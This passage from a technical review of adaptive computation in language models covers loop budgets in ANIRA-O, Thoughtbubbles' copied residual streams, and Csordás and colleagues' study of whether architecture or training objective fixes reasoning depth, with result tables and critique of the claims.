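| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

ANIRA-O saved about half the loops and lost at most 2.6 percentage points, but neither version used more loops on harder problems. The averages cover all the tokens of an answer, which could hide extra loops at a few difficult tokens. It's also possible that more loops wouldn't have helped. The model with all eight loops failed on 94% of the hardest problems, and the penalty on loops discourages loops that don't improve the model's predictions.

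### Extra streams instead of extra layers

A model can also give a difficult token more residual streams. *Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that can copy a stream partway through its layers. The copies go through the remaining layers in parallel, and the model combines them at the end to predict the next token.

At three points in the stack, the model scores every stream twice, once for keeping it and once for copying it. It multiplies each new score by the stream's score so far, so if a stream has a score of 0.9 and its new copying score is 0.8, the copy gets 0.72. The model then keeps the highest-scoring streams and copies, up to a fixed limit. In the largest experiment, that limit was twice the number of tokens. Streams with low scores also write less and receive less attention, so training favors high scores for the useful ones.

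The model never deletes a token's original stream, so later tokens can attend to its keys and values at every layer. This avoids the problem with early exit, where a token has no keys and values at the layers it skips.

These are some of the results for models with 1.9 billion parameters:

| Test | Thoughtbubbles, 20 billion tokens | Thoughtbubbles, 40 billion tokens | Standard, 40 billion tokens |
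|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.68 | 12.09 | 15.03 |
| HellaSwag | 50.0 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 24.5 | 29.5 | 26.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.5 | 32.1 | 31.5 |

Liu and colleagues' model, trained on half as much text as the standard one, was behind it on ARC-Challenge and ahead by only 0.04 points on GSM8K, although they say it won on every test. The perplexity result is much stronger. The 20-billion-token version is also the fairer comparison in terms of computation, because the model can have up to twice as many streams. In smaller models, copying every token's stream from the start used more computation and gave worse perplexity, so it seems to matter where the copies go.

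Liu and colleagues report that the model makes more copies where its next-token prediction is less certain. This adapts the amount of computation but not the depth, because the copies run in parallel through the same number of layers. Like filler tokens, they add working memory without allowing a longer chain of steps.

### Is fixed depth due to the architecture or the training?

Csordás and colleagues asked why ordinary language models seem to use the same depth for easy and hard problems. One possible cause is the architecture, since each layer has its own weights and must learn every operation separately. Another is the training objective, which makes a model predict all the text, including parts it can't work out.

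They tested both on a set of generated math problems, with models of 244 million parameters. One was a standard transformer. The other, MoEUT, is a Universal Transformer that reuses its layers and chooses among different sets of weights, called experts, within them. They trained each model once to predict both questions and answers and once to predict only the answers. These are the accuracies on chains of multiplication and division longer than those in training:

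| Training objective | Standard transformer | MoEUT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 41% | 36% |
| Answers only | 48% | 63% |

Changing only the architecture lowered accuracy by 5 points, changing only the objective raised it by 7, and changing both raised it by 22. Shared layers therefore seem to help with longer problems only if the model isn't also trained to predict the questions, whose numbers are unpredictable.

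Residual erasure gave a slightly different result. MoEUT used more of its layers for the answer even when it had to predict the questions, though the effect was stronger when it didn't. But when it had to predict the questions, it was less accurate than the standard transformer. Using more layers evidently doesn't guarantee a better method, which is consistent with ANIRA's failure on unfamiliar input sizes.

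This is weak evidence for a general explanation because the accuracies come from one kind of problem and the researchers inspected layer use in only four examples. MoEUT also differs from a standard transformer in more than its shared layers, so its mixture-of-experts components could explain some of the gap.

The cause matters for looped language models. Csordás and colleagues argue that models that reason by looping are fundamentally flawed if the objective is the cause, but that looping might be the solution if the cause is the architecture. Geiping and colleagues' model suggests that the objective isn't an absolute barrier. It learned to predict ordinary text, including the unpredictable parts, and its GSM8K score with written reasoning rose from zero with one loop to about a third with 32.
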